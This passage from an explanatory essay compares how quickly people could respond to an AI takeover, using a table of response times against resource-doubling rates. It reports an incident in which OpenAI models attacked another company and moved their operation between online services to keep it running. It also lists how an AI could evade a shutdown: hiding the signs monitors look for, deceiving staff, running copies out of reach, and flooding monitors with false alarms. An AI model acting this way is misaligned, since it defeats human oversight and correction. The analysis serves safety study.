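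AI has made the switch to new cryptographic standards more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, which gives them less than seven months to complete it. The Record reported that three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

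The companies can plan to move this quickly because other people had already spent eight years developing replacement standards and testing their security. But each company controls only its own systems, and millions of other organisations have to make the same change. Switching also won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied, because they can keep the copies until a way to break the encryption becomes available.

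### Which takeovers people could stop in time

The next table shows how many times a hostile AI's resources would double while people completed each response. By the response-window formula, an AI noticed when it holds 0.1% of the world's resources needs about nine more doublings to reach half, and one noticed at 10% needs about 2.3.

| Response time after the warning | Doubling every 100 seconds | Doubling every month | Doubling every year |
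|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (halt order) | 0.35 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2.5 hours (September training run) | 90 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4 months (accord, from signing to standards) | More than 100,000 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 11 years (cryptography, from standards to target) | More than 3 million | 132 | 11 |

Only an automatic or nearly automatic response would be fast enough against something that doubled every 100 seconds. But a software halt couldn't stop grey goo once the nanomachines had left the laboratory, because they wouldn't depend on the company's computers. The halt would have to stop the AI before the first nanomachine existed.

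A takeover that doubled its resources every month would leave time for an agreement like the accord if people noticed it when it held 0.1% of resources, but not if they noticed at 10%. With yearly doubling, there would be time in either case. Replacing infrastructure as slowly as cryptography is usually replaced would take too long even with yearly doubling. Allied mobilisation might also have been too slow if Germany had been able to double its resources every year. Preparation can greatly change this result, since a seven-month switch would take only about 0.6 of a one-year doubling time.

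These comparisons assume that the response works once people complete it. A takeover by an AI that already managed an army might be over within days, whatever its share of the world's resources. OpenAI's halt could stop such a takeover in time only if the AI still ran entirely on computers that OpenAI controlled. Large models run in data centres around the world, and experts quoted by Stan warned that a company may not control all of them. Gradual disempowerment would leave decades to respond, enough even for the slow work of replacing cryptography, but it may never trigger an alert.

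The bigger problem with applying these times to a takeover is that most of these cases had no adversary. The program that sold futures in 2010 was not designed to defeat the trading pause. As far as OpenAI has reported, the September model was looking for an answer to a question and did nothing to keep itself running. The companies in the accord volunteered, and a weak encryption method cannot act to prevent its replacement. The nearest exception came in July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked another company over a weekend and moved their operation between online services to keep it going.

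An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown could slow every step of the human response. It could hide the signs that monitors look for, give staff a convincing innocent explanation, and run copies on computers outside the company's reach. It could also cause so many false alarms that people turned off the automatic stop. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a million. The agents would be halted unnecessarily ten times a day even if no AI were trying to cause false alarms.

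How many false alarms people will accept depends on how much harm a halt does. Five seconds without futures trading did investors little harm, and OpenAI could interrupt a training run without serious consequences. If an AI were running a country's hospitals and power grid, a mistaken 35-second halt might kill people, so officials would want to be much surer of the danger before they allowed a halt. Automatic responses fast enough to counter a sudden takeover are therefore easiest to use before people depend on the AI.
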